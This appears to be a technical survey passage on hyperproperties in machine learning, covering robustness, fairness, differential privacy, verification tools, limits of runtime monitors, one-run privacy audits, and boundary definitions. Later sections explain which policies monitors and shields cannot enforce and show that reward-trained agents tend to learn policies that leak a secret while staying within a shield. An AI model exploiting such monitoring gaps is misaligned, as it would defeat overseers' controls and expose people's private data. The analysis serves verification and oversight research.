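Small changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a network mislabel it. Robustness is the requirement that small changes in the input have little effect on the output. Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one reference input x₀, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign. One way to state it is

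for every x within distance r of x₀, f(x) = "stop sign".

This is a trace property, and in fact a safety property, because one wrong answer proves a violation. Another way to state it leaves out the correct label:

for every x within distance r of x₀, f(x) = f(x₀).

The second version compares two runs. A model that always outputs "stop sign" satisfies it, and so does a model that always outputs "speed limit". An equivalent trace property would have to contain all the traces of both models, so every model that outputs only these two labels would satisfy it. The second version is therefore 2-safety, not a trace property.

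*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes local robustness in the second way but calls it a safety property. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) uses the same formula and counts it as a trace property. This makes sense in practice because someone checking a particular network can run it once on x₀, treat the resulting label as a constant, and then check every other run separately. Formally, the second version is a union of lifts of trace properties, one for each label, and the network's label for x₀ determines which one applies.

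Global robustness has no fixed reference input. It requires that

for all x and x′ in some region, if x and x′ are at most r apart, then f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most d.

Here f(x) is a numerical score. If it were a label, the model would have to give every input in a region without gaps the same label, because one could get from any input to any other in steps shorter than r, and no such step could change the label. Global robustness is 2-safety, and Fukuda and colleagues classify it as a hyperproperty.

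The words "local" and "global" describe how much of the input space a requirement covers, not how many runs it compares. Francobaldi and colleagues keep these two distinctions separate. Authors also use "global" for regions of different sizes. In Fukuda and colleagues' experiments on images, it refers to a small box around one image, in which no pixel may change by more than 12/256 of its range.

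### Fairness as noninterference

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, attribute the idea to a 2012 paper by Dwork and others. They use a strict version, in which s is a protected attribute such as race and x is everything else the model receives:

for all x, s₁ and s₂, f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂).

The requirement that a protected attribute not affect a model's decision is noninterference with that attribute as the high input, although an attribute such as race need not be secret. For a deterministic model, the requirement is also a 2-safety hyperproperty, since two applicants who differ only in race and receive different answers are enough to prove a violation.

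A model that never receives the protected attribute satisfies this definition. Its answers may still vary with race through a correlated feature such as a postcode, because the definition holds x fixed. The definition is also unsuitable for models that make random choices. If a school allocates its last places by lottery, two identical applicants may receive different answers, which violates the definition just as the coin-tossing diary assistant violates observational determinism. Fairness in a lottery has to be defined using the third view, as equal probabilities for both applicants.

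Francobaldi and colleagues express several requirements in one template, which limits how much two outputs may differ when the inputs differ in a certain way:

| Requirement | How the two inputs may differ | What must hold for the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | Every feature by at most r | They differ by at most d |
| Individual fairness | Protected features by any amount, other features not at all | They differ by at most d |
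| Monotonicity | Chosen features are higher in the second input, other features are equal | The second output is not lower |

Monotonicity would require, for example, that a credit score never fall when the applicant's income rises and nothing else changes. All three requirements are 2-safety for deterministic models, so the fourth view applies directly, and a verifier can run the network beside a copy of itself and look for a pair of runs that violates the requirement.

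### Comparing a network with its copy

Most of the networks in this research consist of neurons that calculate a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and a thousand neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. To avoid checking them all, verifiers work from the input to the output, calculating an interval for each neuron that contains all its possible values. If the interval for the difference between the two copies' outputs lies between −d and d, the network is robust. Otherwise, the network may still be robust, because the intervals may be wider than the actual ranges of values.

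Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, reduces this error by tracking the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy. If the two weighted sums differ by Δ, the difference lies between 0 and Δ after the neurons replace negative sums with 0. When Δ could be positive or negative, the usual approximation also allows impossible combinations, such as a positive difference that becomes negative. SABRE eliminates those combinations by splitting the problem into the cases Δ ≥ 0 and Δ ≤ 0. It repeats the split with other neurons until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

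In a tiny example, splitting on one such difference narrows the final difference to between −0.067 and 0.15. Splitting on a neuron in only one copy, as earlier methods do, gives a range of −0.15 to 0.15.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. They first ran RaVeN, an earlier tool that calculates intervals without splitting, then used SABRE on the problems RaVeN could not solve.

| Network's task | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Time limit |
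|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 7 minutes |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 10 minutes |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

Together, the two tools solved 319 problems, or 39%. Two variants that split on neurons in a single copy added 93 and 98 problems to RaVeN's total, while SABRE added 204. On CIFAR, however, the variants added 28 and 31 problems and SABRE added 23, with most of the gap coming from problems with the smallest allowed input change. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this gap to the CIFAR network having many neurons whose sums could be either positive or negative, so each split helps only a little.

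These networks are tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters, yet more than half of the problems remained unsolved.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the large network

Francobaldi and colleagues avoid analysing a large network by changing its design. In their SMiLE framework, the large network calculates a few intermediate values, and two much simpler networks calculate a lower and an upper bound for each of them. The model moves any value outside its bounds to the nearest bound, then calculates the final score. A solver only has to examine the bounds and the last step. It proves the requirement for all values between the bounds, so the proof holds whatever the large network calculates.

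The bounds act as a specification with open choices, and the large network is one of its refinements. Although the proof covers every refinement, it doesn't require determinism, unlike the first view, because the requirement has a tolerance d. An input is always similar to itself, so at any single input the bounds may allow scores up to d apart. If d were 0, they could allow only one score for each input, and the model would have to be deterministic.

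During training, the solver searches for pairs of inputs that violate the requirement, and the training procedure penalises these violations. Afterwards, the procedure keeps adjusting the model until the solver proves that no violation remains. The procedure succeeded for all 39 models in the study: 9 for monotonicity, 15 for robustness and 15 for fairness.

The robustness models use the sign of a score to decide whether a handwritten digit is a zero. Once the solver has proved global robustness, a single run is enough to show that an answer is safe. If the score is more than d away from 0, no change of up to r per pixel can flip the answer. SMiLE classified and checked 1,000 images in 0.03 seconds. CROWN-IBP, which trains for local robustness and must calculate new bounds for each image, took 11.2 seconds. Training took about 2.1 hours for SMiLE and 3.9 hours for CROWN-IBP.

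SMiLE was less accurate than CROWN-IBP. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, SMiLE guaranteed correct answers for 97.6% of images, compared with 99.9% for CROWN-IBP. When pixels could change by up to 0.1, the figures were 90.6% and 99.0%. A model that always answered "not a zero" would score nearly as well as SMiLE's 90.6%, because only about one digit in ten is a zero and changing the pixels would never change the model's answer.

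For fairness, Francobaldi and colleagues limited how much a change of race could affect predictions of reoffending, law school admission and crime rates. Their models were more accurate than CertiFair's and at least as fair. CertiFair encourages fairness during training but gives no guarantee for individual inputs. Since their limit is not zero, a change of race could still change the decision for someone whose score is close to the threshold.

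### Training that starts from a fair network

Zhang and Sun aim for exact fairness with a method that resembles the second view. They start with a provably fair network and allow only updates that should keep it fair.

The first step is easy because a network whose weights are all close to zero gives nearly the same output for every input. Zhang and Sun built one such network, with 124 hidden neurons, for each of six datasets. The verifier Fairify proved all six fair, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. In earlier research on 25 conventionally trained classifiers, Fairify proved 19 unfair and left the other 6 undecided.

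During training, the method randomly replaces the protected attribute with another value. Zhang and Sun choose the replacement probability so that the attribute's effects on the updates cancel out on average.

They then changed the protected attribute of each person in the test data and checked whether the network's answer changed. It never changed for any of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With standard training, the answer stayed the same for 80.4% of people on average, but for only 25.6% in a dataset about which law students pass the bar exam. The new method lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 80.2%. On census data, it took 122 seconds to train the network, about 2% longer than standard training, while a rival method with a local fairness guarantee took 497 seconds.

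Zhang and Sun describe the trained networks as provably fair for all inputs, but their main theorem shows only that an update preserves fairness in expectation. The updates in an actual training run are random, and even a small drift could change the decision for someone close to the threshold. Because Zhang and Sun verified the initial networks but not the trained ones, the perfect scores are good evidence of fairness for people like those in the test data, but they don't prove it for everyone. A developer who needs certainty can leave the protected attribute out of the inputs.

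### Differential privacy

Robustness and fairness concern a model's predictions, whereas differential privacy protects the people whose data went into it. Here a run takes a dataset as input, and its output is whatever the algorithm publishes, such as an average or a trained network. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one record. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, give the standard definition. A randomized algorithm A is ε-differentially private if

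Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

for all neighbours D and D′ and every set O of outputs. Since D and D′ can swap places, one person's record can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

Differential privacy is a hyperproperty that compares probabilities, so it belongs to the third view. Clarkson and Schneider's argument about probabilistic noninterference also applies to differential privacy, which is therefore hypersafety for algorithms with finitely many states. But it is not k-safety for any k, because a violation may depend on arbitrarily many traces, each very unlikely.

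When ε is 0, the definition becomes probabilistic noninterference between neighbouring datasets. Adding and removing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so if no single step changes the output probabilities, they must be the same for all datasets. An algorithm that reveals anything about its data therefore needs a positive ε.

The same chain of neighbours shows how an algorithm can reveal facts about a population while protecting individuals. If two datasets are k steps apart, the probability of a result can differ by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, changing one record can change the probability of a result by at most about 1%, but changing a thousand records can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000.

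### Randomized response

Randomized response is a way to ask people sensitive questions, which Zhang and Sun trace to Warner in 1965 and use for the replacements in their training method. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are ill. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and

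Pr(yes | ill) = ¾

Pr(yes | well) = ¼.

The ratio is 3 for both "yes" and "no", so the survey is ε-differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

The survey can still estimate how common the illness is. If a share p of the population is ill, the expected share of "yes" answers is ¼ + p/2, so 40% "yes" answers suggest that 30% of people are ill. Any one answer reveals little about the person who gave it. If 1% of people are ill, a "yes" raises the probability that the respondent is ill from 1% to about 3%. In terms of the third view, each answer leaks at most 0.19 bits. But if someone answers the same question ten times with fresh coin flips, the ratio can reach 3¹⁰, about 59,000.

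The refinement paradox appears if a specification leaves out the coins and simply allows a person to answer "yes" or "no". This specification has the same four traces as the loosest diary assistant, and it satisfies generalized noninterference. Always telling the truth is a valid refinement, but it reveals the person's true answer, so it isn't differentially private for any ε.

Writing the probabilities into the specification prevents this, but they need not be exact. Suppose the specification requires telling the truth with some probability between ¼ and ¾. An implementer may choose any probability in this range, even a different one for ill people than for healthy people. The probability of a "yes" lies between ¼ and ¾ in both groups, so the two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of at most 3. Every refinement is therefore differentially private with ε = ln 3. Probabilistic noninterference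 would require the same probability of "yes" for everyone. As with SMiLE's bounds, a tolerance in the requirement gives the implementer some freedom.

### Labels that need no noise

Developers commonly make neural network training differentially private by adding noise to the network's updates. The noise has to protect every possible dataset, including ones nobody will ever use, and this can make the network much less accurate. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen therefore use individual differential privacy, a weaker requirement that compares a given dataset D only with its neighbours. It does not compare those neighbours with their other neighbours, so the chain of comparisons that made ε = 0 useless stops after one step. An algorithm can satisfy this requirement with ε = 0 and still publish something informative.

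In their setting, users submit an input and receive only a label. The developer could train one network on all of D, and then one more for each record, leaving that record out. If all these networks give an input the same label, the label doesn't depend on any one record and needs no noise. In the experiments, checking this for each input reduced accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, but took an average of 25 seconds per answer because it involved thousands of networks.

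Their system, LUCID, does most of its computation in advance. For each label, it calculates a bound on how confident the main network can be in that label when one of the other networks disagrees. Confidence here means the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If the confidence is above the bound, LUCID returns the label unchanged. Otherwise, it picks a label at random, with probabilities that depend on ε. When ε is 0, all labels are equally likely. LUCID also stores its random answers, so a user cannot average out the noise by repeating a query.

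Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on 11 networks, most of them with 100 to 200 hidden neurons, that classify data such as census records and credit card clients. Calculating the bounds took 4.8 hours on average, after which each answer took 0.16 milliseconds. With ε = 0, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on average and by 5.1 at most. They also tested two methods that add noise during training. With ε = 1, accuracy fell by 14.3 points using DP-SGD and by 2.7 using ALIBI.

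This comparison favours LUCID, because the other methods give a stronger guarantee that covers all datasets. DP-SGD also protects the network's parameters, so a developer could publish the whole network, whereas LUCID's guarantee covers only the labels. On three of the networks, DP-SGD did little or no better than guessing. Without those three, its average loss was 3.9 points.

LUCID combines the third and fourth views. For confident answers, it compares deterministic networks, as in the fourth view. It uses the third view's probabilities only for inputs on which the networks might disagree.

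### Estimating probabilities by sampling

If nobody can analyse an algorithm's code, one can estimate the probabilities by running it many times. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) introduces a logic for this purpose. The logic replaces HyperLTL's "for all" and "there is" with the maximum, minimum and average over traces. It can express probabilistic noninterference as a limit on the largest difference between two probabilities.

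Averages are the easy part. To estimate a probability to within t, with a chance of at most q of being further off, it is enough to take

ln(2/q) / (2t²)

independent samples. For a margin of 0.02 and 95% confidence, that is about 4,600. The maximum is harder to estimate because the worst case may never turn up in a sample. Ahmadian and Torfah fit a curve to the highest values they have seen and extrapolate. When a formula asks for the maximum of an average, their tool has to estimate a new average for each sample, so the numbers multiply.

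They tested the method on security systems, not on neural networks. In one test, they estimated an attacker's chance of guessing a password with the best single guess. For the largest dictionary, of size 10¹², the tool took 37 million samples and 322 seconds. It estimated the chance at 0.052, and the true value was 0.050. In another test, they estimated how much a chip's power consumption reveals about a secret key. With 16-bit registers, the tool took 341 million samples and 23 minutes. Its estimate was 21.2 millivolts, and the true value was 22.

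The method can miss rare violations. For some models, an exact model checker found a violation while the statistical tool reported that the requirement held, because the violation's probability was smaller than the tool's margin of error.

Rare violations matter for differential privacy because it limits the ratio of two probabilities, not their difference. Suppose an algorithm publishes its entire dataset once in every 10,000 runs. For two neighbouring datasets, the probability of publishing a given one of them differs by only 0.0001, far less than a margin of 0.02. But the ratio is infinite, because the algorithm can never publish a dataset it didn't receive, so the algorithm is not differentially private for any ε. A tester would need about 10,000 runs to expect to see one violation. That many runs is practical for a survey but not when each run trains a large network, although auditors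 can get some evidence about privacy from a single training run.

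## What one observed action shows about respect for a boundary

Suppose a friend asks the diary assistant where to eat, and it recommends A. The owner is well, so an auditor who can see the diary records the trace (0, A). Both secure and leaky assistants can produce this trace.

Nine sets of traces cover both values of the diary bit. Each run the auditor sees rules out the sets that do not contain it:

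| Runs seen | Sets still possible | Satisfy generalized noninterference | Satisfy observational determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, A) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, A) and (1, A) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, A) and (1, B) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After one run, a third of the remaining sets satisfy generalized noninterference, the same share as before. The friend learns even less than the auditor because the friend doesn't see the diary bit, so for the friend, a recommendation of A rules out only the assistant that always recommends B.

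An auditor who has seen all four traces can confirm generalized noninterference, but only because this example has no other traces. Real systems have too many possible traces for anyone to see them all.

### Permitted and denied choices

An observer who can restart a black box sees which choices it permits, but Clarkson and Schneider point out that the observer never sees which choices it denies. Suppose the observer has seen one run that starts in state a and another that starts in state b. These runs show that the system permits both starting states, but they don't show that it denies a third, c, because the observer can't distinguish a run that hasn't happened yet from one that can't happen.

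They call a hyperproperty O observable when

for every T ∈ O there is a finite set M of finite traces with M ≤ T, such that T′ ∈ O for every T′ with M ≤ T′.

If a system satisfies an observable hyperproperty O, an observer can find that out in finite time, and nothing seen later will overturn the conclusion. Hypersafety properties are exactly the hyperproperties whose violation is observable in this sense. In topology, the observable hyperproperties are the open sets, hypersafety properties are the closed sets and hyperliveness properties are the dense sets.

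Refuting observational determinism takes two runs, but no finite number of runs can confirm it for an unknown black box. An assistant that has recommended A a thousand times may still recommend B the next time.

No finite number of runs can refute generalized noninterference, and if the observer doesn't know which traces are possible, no finite number can confirm it either. For example, the assistant might later recommend a third restaurant, but only when its owner is ill.

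### Monitoring a system as it runs

A run-time monitor is a program that observes a system's executions and reports whether the system meets a requirement. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) calls a requirement monitorable if every finite observation has some continuation that permanently establishes whether the requirement is met or violated. If a requirement isn't monitorable, the monitor can reach a point after which no further observation could justify a verdict.

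Monitoring provably fails for a large class of requirements that combine "for all" with "there is", such as "for every run there is another run that shows the opposite bit at every step". Whatever the monitor has observed so far, the system might be able to produce every possible trace, which would meet the requirement, or all its runs might show a 1 at the same later step, which would violate it.

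Requirements that use only "for all" are easier to monitor, but a monitor can only detect violations of them. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, prove that a finite observation can confirm such a requirement only if every system meets it. Even detecting violations is sometimes impossible, as when the requirement is that some event keep recurring forever. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) shows that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a HyperLTL formula is monitorable when the formula doesn't mix "for all" and "there is". This makes the problem one of the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

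Knowledge of the code can make a single run conclusive. Suppose an auditor has proved from the code that the assistant never recommends A when its owner is ill. If the auditor then sees the assistant recommend A once, they can conclude that it violates generalized noninterference, because (1, A) can never occur.

Stucki and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring. They apply it to data minimization, the principle in European privacy law that a program should collect only the data it uses. Their monitor gathers possible evidence of a violation from actual runs, then uses a program analyser to check whether any other run could show that there was no violation. The analyser works with approximations, so the monitor sometimes gives no verdict.

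Chalupa and colleagues instead give the monitor a generator, a function that constructs runs for comparison. One of their example policies requires every run to look to the public like some run that began in a public state. The generator has to produce everything the public could see in such runs, but it may also produce things that no real run would show. If an observed run matches nothing the generator produces, the system violates the policy. A match is inconclusive, because the generated run may not correspond to any real one.

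The constructed runs need not be possible runs of the system. Linearizability, for example, requires overlapping operations on shared data to have the same results as if they had happened one at a time in some order. A monitor can check this by trying every possible order, since a finite run has only finitely many. The requirement contains a "there is", but it is monitorable because the monitor can construct the runs it needs instead of having to observe them.

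### What a monitor can prevent

Some monitors also intervene. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers monitors that watch the steps of one execution and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems work this way. Schneider proves that they can enforce only safety properties:

1. The monitor sees only one execution, so the policy must accept or reject each execution separately.
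2. The monitor cannot see the future. If an execution would be unacceptable were it to end now, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right.
3. Whenever the monitor rejects an execution, it does so after finitely many steps.

Access control and deadlines for answering requests meet these conditions, but noninterference fails the first. The converse is false because some safety properties have no such monitor.

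A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property, such as "recommend only A", but this also stops harmless executions. Schneider's extreme example is a policy that forbids all executions.

Stopping extra executions never violates a safety property, but it can violate noninterference, for the same reason that refinement can. Suppose the assistant may recommend either restaurant regardless of what the diary contains, and a monitor stops it from recommending B when its owner is well. A friend can then infer that the owner is ill from hearing B, or that the owner is well from getting no answer.

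Later researchers gave monitors more ways to intervene. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes edit automata, which can insert, suppress or replace actions and can therefore enforce some liveness properties too. An edit automaton could hide the diary bit by replacing every recommendation with A, but it would then be enforcing a trace property, "the assistant recommends A", which is stricter than noninterference.

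### Repeating a run with a different secret

After the assistant recommends A, an auditor who controls it can restore its earlier state, change the diary bit from 0 to 1 and ask the same question again. If the assistant now recommends B, the two runs show that it violates observational determinism. If it recommends A again, the auditor has learned only about that question and that state.

If the assistant makes random choices, the auditor must also reuse the random seed, since otherwise those choices could explain the difference. Even with the same seed, a difference shows only that the secret affects the output, not that an outsider learns anything from it. For example, the one-bit cipher with a fair random key produces such a difference but keeps its message secret from anyone who doesn't know the key.

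### Many secrets in one run

A single run can be strong evidence if the secret is long and random. Suppose an auditor writes a random ten-digit number in the diary, and the assistant then tells a friend that number. An assistant that ignores the diary would have at most a one in ten billion chance of giving that number, compared with one in two if the secret were a single random bit. The run still proves nothing in the possibilistic theory, because an assistant that always gives that number would produce the same trace.

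Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many random bits to audit differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. An ordinary audit estimates these probabilities by running the training algorithm hundreds of times. Their method needs only one run:

1. Choose a set of training examples, called canaries, and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
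2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score that tends to be higher if the model was trained on it. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest scores were not, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). For ε = ln 3, this is ¾, the probability that someone in the illness survey gives the true answer. The guesses all depend on the same trained model, so it isn't obvious that an auditor can treat them as separate trials. Steinke and colleagues prove that many correct guesses are no more likely than if each guess were independently correct with this maximum probability. Too many correct guesses are therefore evidence that ε is larger than claimed.

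If 80 of 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.96. If 800 of 1,000 are correct, the lower bound is 1.25. With more guesses at the same success rate, the bound approaches ln 4, about 1.39. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 give a lower bound of only about 3.5.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. With access to every intermediate version of the model, they obtained a lower bound of 1.8 on ε. The proof for the same training run gave an upper bound of 4.

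An audit gives only a lower bound on privacy loss, so it can show that a privacy claim is false, perhaps because of a programming error, but not that it is true. A low bound may mean that the algorithm protects privacy well or merely that the auditor guessed badly. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that a better guessing method raised the lower bound by up to three times in some cases. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, point out that turning each score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. They get tighter bounds by adding up the canaries' signals, since the total approximately follows a normal distribution.

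### Leaks that a one-run audit misses

Better guessing can't solve every problem. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, describe three algorithms that are not differentially private for any ε, although even the best possible one-run audit may do little better than chance:

- One algorithm publishes a single record, chosen at random. The auditor learns nothing about the other records, so almost all of a large number of guesses are blind.
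- Another publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best auditor is right with probability ½ + p/2, which is 50.005% for the earlier example of one run in 10,000.
- A third takes one bit from each person and publishes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Someone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them can only guess.

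Differential privacy has to protect every record, whatever the algorithm outputs, even against someone who knows all the other records. A one-run audit tests how well typical outputs protect the records the auditor guesses about, and the auditor doesn't know the other coin tosses.

Keinan and colleagues prove exactly when a one-run audit can approach the true ε. As the number of canaries grows, the output must expose more and more of them, without limit, almost as much as ε allows. The illness survey meets this condition because each answer depends on one person's data and coin tosses.

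DP-SGD is harder to audit because it adds together the effects of many examples. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, compare each canary to a bit sent through a noisy channel and call this problem interference between bits. They recommend avoiding interference wherever possible, for example by using a separate run for each bit, but separate runs give up the main advantage of a one-run audit.

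Auditors can also reduce interference by making each canary affect a different coordinate of the model's updates. Keinan and colleagues tried this on a simulated DP-SGD run with 1,000 coordinates and a privacy guarantee of ε = 2. With 100 guesses, the average lower bound was 0.49 for one canary per coordinate and 0.62 for eight. Sharing coordinates helped because it gave the auditor more canaries to choose from, but adding too many made the results worse. In a simpler test with a single update, they told the auditor whether each guess was right before the next one. The auditor could then subtract the effects of canaries it already knew, and adding more canaries continued to help.

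### Sample size for a randomized assistant

The diary assistant gives one recommendation per run, so testing whether its probabilities depend on the diary takes many runs. Suppose it recommends A 50% of the time when its owner is well and 60% of the time when its owner is ill. If the owner is equally likely to be well or ill, each recommendation leaks only about 0.007 bits about the owner's health.

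One recommendation is very weak evidence of this leak. Suppose an auditor initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to leak in this way or to always toss a fair coin. After seeing it recommend A while its owner is ill, the auditor should raise the probability that it leaks from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

To detect a difference between two probabilities p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs needed for each value of the secret is

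n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power, so the test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none and detects a difference of the stated size 80% of the time. The formula gives about 385 runs for each value of the bit to tell 50% from 60%, or 770 in total. Telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000 runs for each value.

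The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the assistant doesn't change between them. A result of "no difference" doesn't rule out a small gap, since a test designed to detect a gap of ten percentage points will usually miss a gap of one.

### Boundaries as probabilities and counterfactuals

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and other living systems. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a boundary by how information flows across it. He divides the world into a system's inside, its actions, its perceptions and the environment. The actions and perceptions form the system's boundary. Information should leave through the actions and enter through the perceptions.

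Let I(X; Y | Z) be the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Y tells us about X when we already know Z. Critch defines two quantities at each time t:

- Infiltration is I(inside and actions at t + 1; environment at t | inside, actions and perceptions at t).
- Exfiltration is I(perceptions and environment at t + 1; inside at t | actions, perceptions and environment at t).

He then combines the values for different times, for example by averaging them or taking the maximum. If both results are zero, the boundary is perfect.

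For example, suppose the diary bit is part of the owner's inside, the assistant is part of the environment, and nothing outside the owner gives any clue to the bit. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the assistant secretly copies it from the diary, exfiltration at that step is 1 bit. If the owner tells the assistant about the illness, the information leaves through the owner's actions, so exfiltration is zero. Noninterference would forbid both flows if it treated the diary bit as high and the assistant as a low observer.

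Infiltration and exfiltration both depend on a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, so a single history does not determine either. If we gave the observed history a probability of 1, nothing would be uncertain, and both quantities would be zero however we divided up the world. The single-trace proof works similarly, since a system with only one trace satisfies observational determinism.

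A state in Critch's model includes every detail of the world, so even a long history is unlikely to repeat one exactly. To treat that history as many trials, an investigator would have to group similar states and assume that the system behaves the same way in all of them. The result also depends on the chosen distribution of histories. If nothing in those histories disturbs the system, even an arbitrary division of the world may seem to have a good boundary.

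Critch also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms may open their membranes to exchange DNA. This isn't a violation if each opens its membrane according to its own decision rule, which determines how it acts in different situations. An observer who sees one exchange doesn't see the rule.

The researcher Davidad defines piercing a boundary counterfactually. The definition starts from a causal model in which the inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse, relative to the best model that allows other connections between inside and outside, than it would have without the action. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a person's boundary, because the model already includes hearing, but a sound loud enough to cause injury does.

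By this definition, the same action can pierce a boundary in one situation and not in another. Surrounding someone with concrete probably pierces their boundary, because people can normally walk from one street to the next, as the model predicts. If the person is already imprisoned, more concrete doesn't make the predictions any worse. A video of someone pouring the concrete doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so an observer also needs a causal model or evidence from comparable cases.

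### Violations visible in a single run

One objection to these definitions is that many boundary violations are obvious from a single run. If the owner forbids the assistant to open the diary, a reliable log that shows it doing so proves a violation, whatever happens in other runs. This rule is a trace property, specifically a safety property. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, lists "Only Alice can read file F" as a policy that a monitor can enforce, and the requirement that one value not be correlated with another as a policy that it cannot.

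Such rules have practical advantages. Nobody has to choose a distribution over histories or work out what would otherwise have happened, and a monitor can block a forbidden read before the assistant sees the diary.

However, a rule against reading the diary differs from a rule against revealing what it contains. An assistant might read the diary to remind its owner to take some medicine, yet always recommend A to friends, which would break the first rule without telling them anything about the illness. Another assistant might infer the illness from pharmacy receipts without ever opening the diary, then reveal it by recommending B.

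A single run without a forbidden read also doesn't show that the assistant will never open the diary. But a monitor that checks every run can enforce the rule without predicting what the assistant will do, because it only has to recognise a forbidden read when the assistant attempts one.

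## Whether a confidentiality guarantee survives policy learning

The four responses to the refinement paradox differ over who makes the choices a specification leaves open and whether the chooser can see the secret. The first assumes that the chooser sees the secret and may use it, so it leaves open no choice whose outcome an observer could see. The second also lets the chooser see the secret, but accepts only refinements that do not reveal it. The third assumes that a random process with known probabilities makes each choice. The fourth assumes nothing about the chooser and examines the finished system.

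When developers train an agent, an optimization procedure selects for policies that earn the most reward. If the agent can see a secret and gets more reward by using it, training will tend to produce a policy that uses it, even if nobody wants a leak.

### Learned policies as refinements

A learned policy is the rule, produced by training, by which an agent picks its actions. Write each state as (x, u), where u is the secret and x is everything else. A permissive specification gives a non-empty set A(x, u) of allowed actions for each state. A learned policy π complies with the specification if

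π(x, u) ∈ A(x, u) for every x and u.

The specification allows every trace that such a policy can produce, so the policy refines it. A policy that acts at random also refines it, as long as it picks only allowed actions.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, developers can enforce these sets with a "shield". *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) describes a shield that checks whether each action the agent proposes is safe. Shielding preserves all trace properties of the specification, however the training turns out, because refinement preserves them.

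Shielding does not prevent a policy's choices from depending on a secret. If the diary assistant may recommend A or B whatever the diary contains, a learned policy can recommend A when the bit is 0 and B when it is 1. The shield blocks neither recommendation, because both are allowed. Naumann and Ngo's two-bit specification also allows two results in each state, and most of the deterministic policies that comply with it leak.

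A shield can even force a policy to leak the secret. Suppose restaurant A is unsafe for people who are ill and restaurant B admits only people who are ill. The assistant may then recommend only A if its owner is well and only B if its owner is ill, so every policy that complies reveals whether the owner is ill. A policy can comply and keep the secret only if, for each x, the allowed set A(x, u) contains at least one action that is the same for every value of u.

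### When using the secret pays

The share of compliant policies that leak says little about which policy training will find. That depends on the reward. Suppose the owner will join the friend for dinner, and prefers A when well and B when ill. The assistant earns 1 if its recommendation suits the owner and 0 if it doesn't, and the owner is equally likely to be well or ill. Let p₀ be the probability that the assistant recommends B when the owner is well, and p₁ the probability when the owner is ill. The average reward is

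½(1 − p₀) + ½p₁ = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀).

Probabilistic noninterference requires p₀ = p₁, so every secure policy earns exactly 0.5, and any policy that earns more must leak. The best policy has p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1, so it earns 1 and reveals the whole bit.

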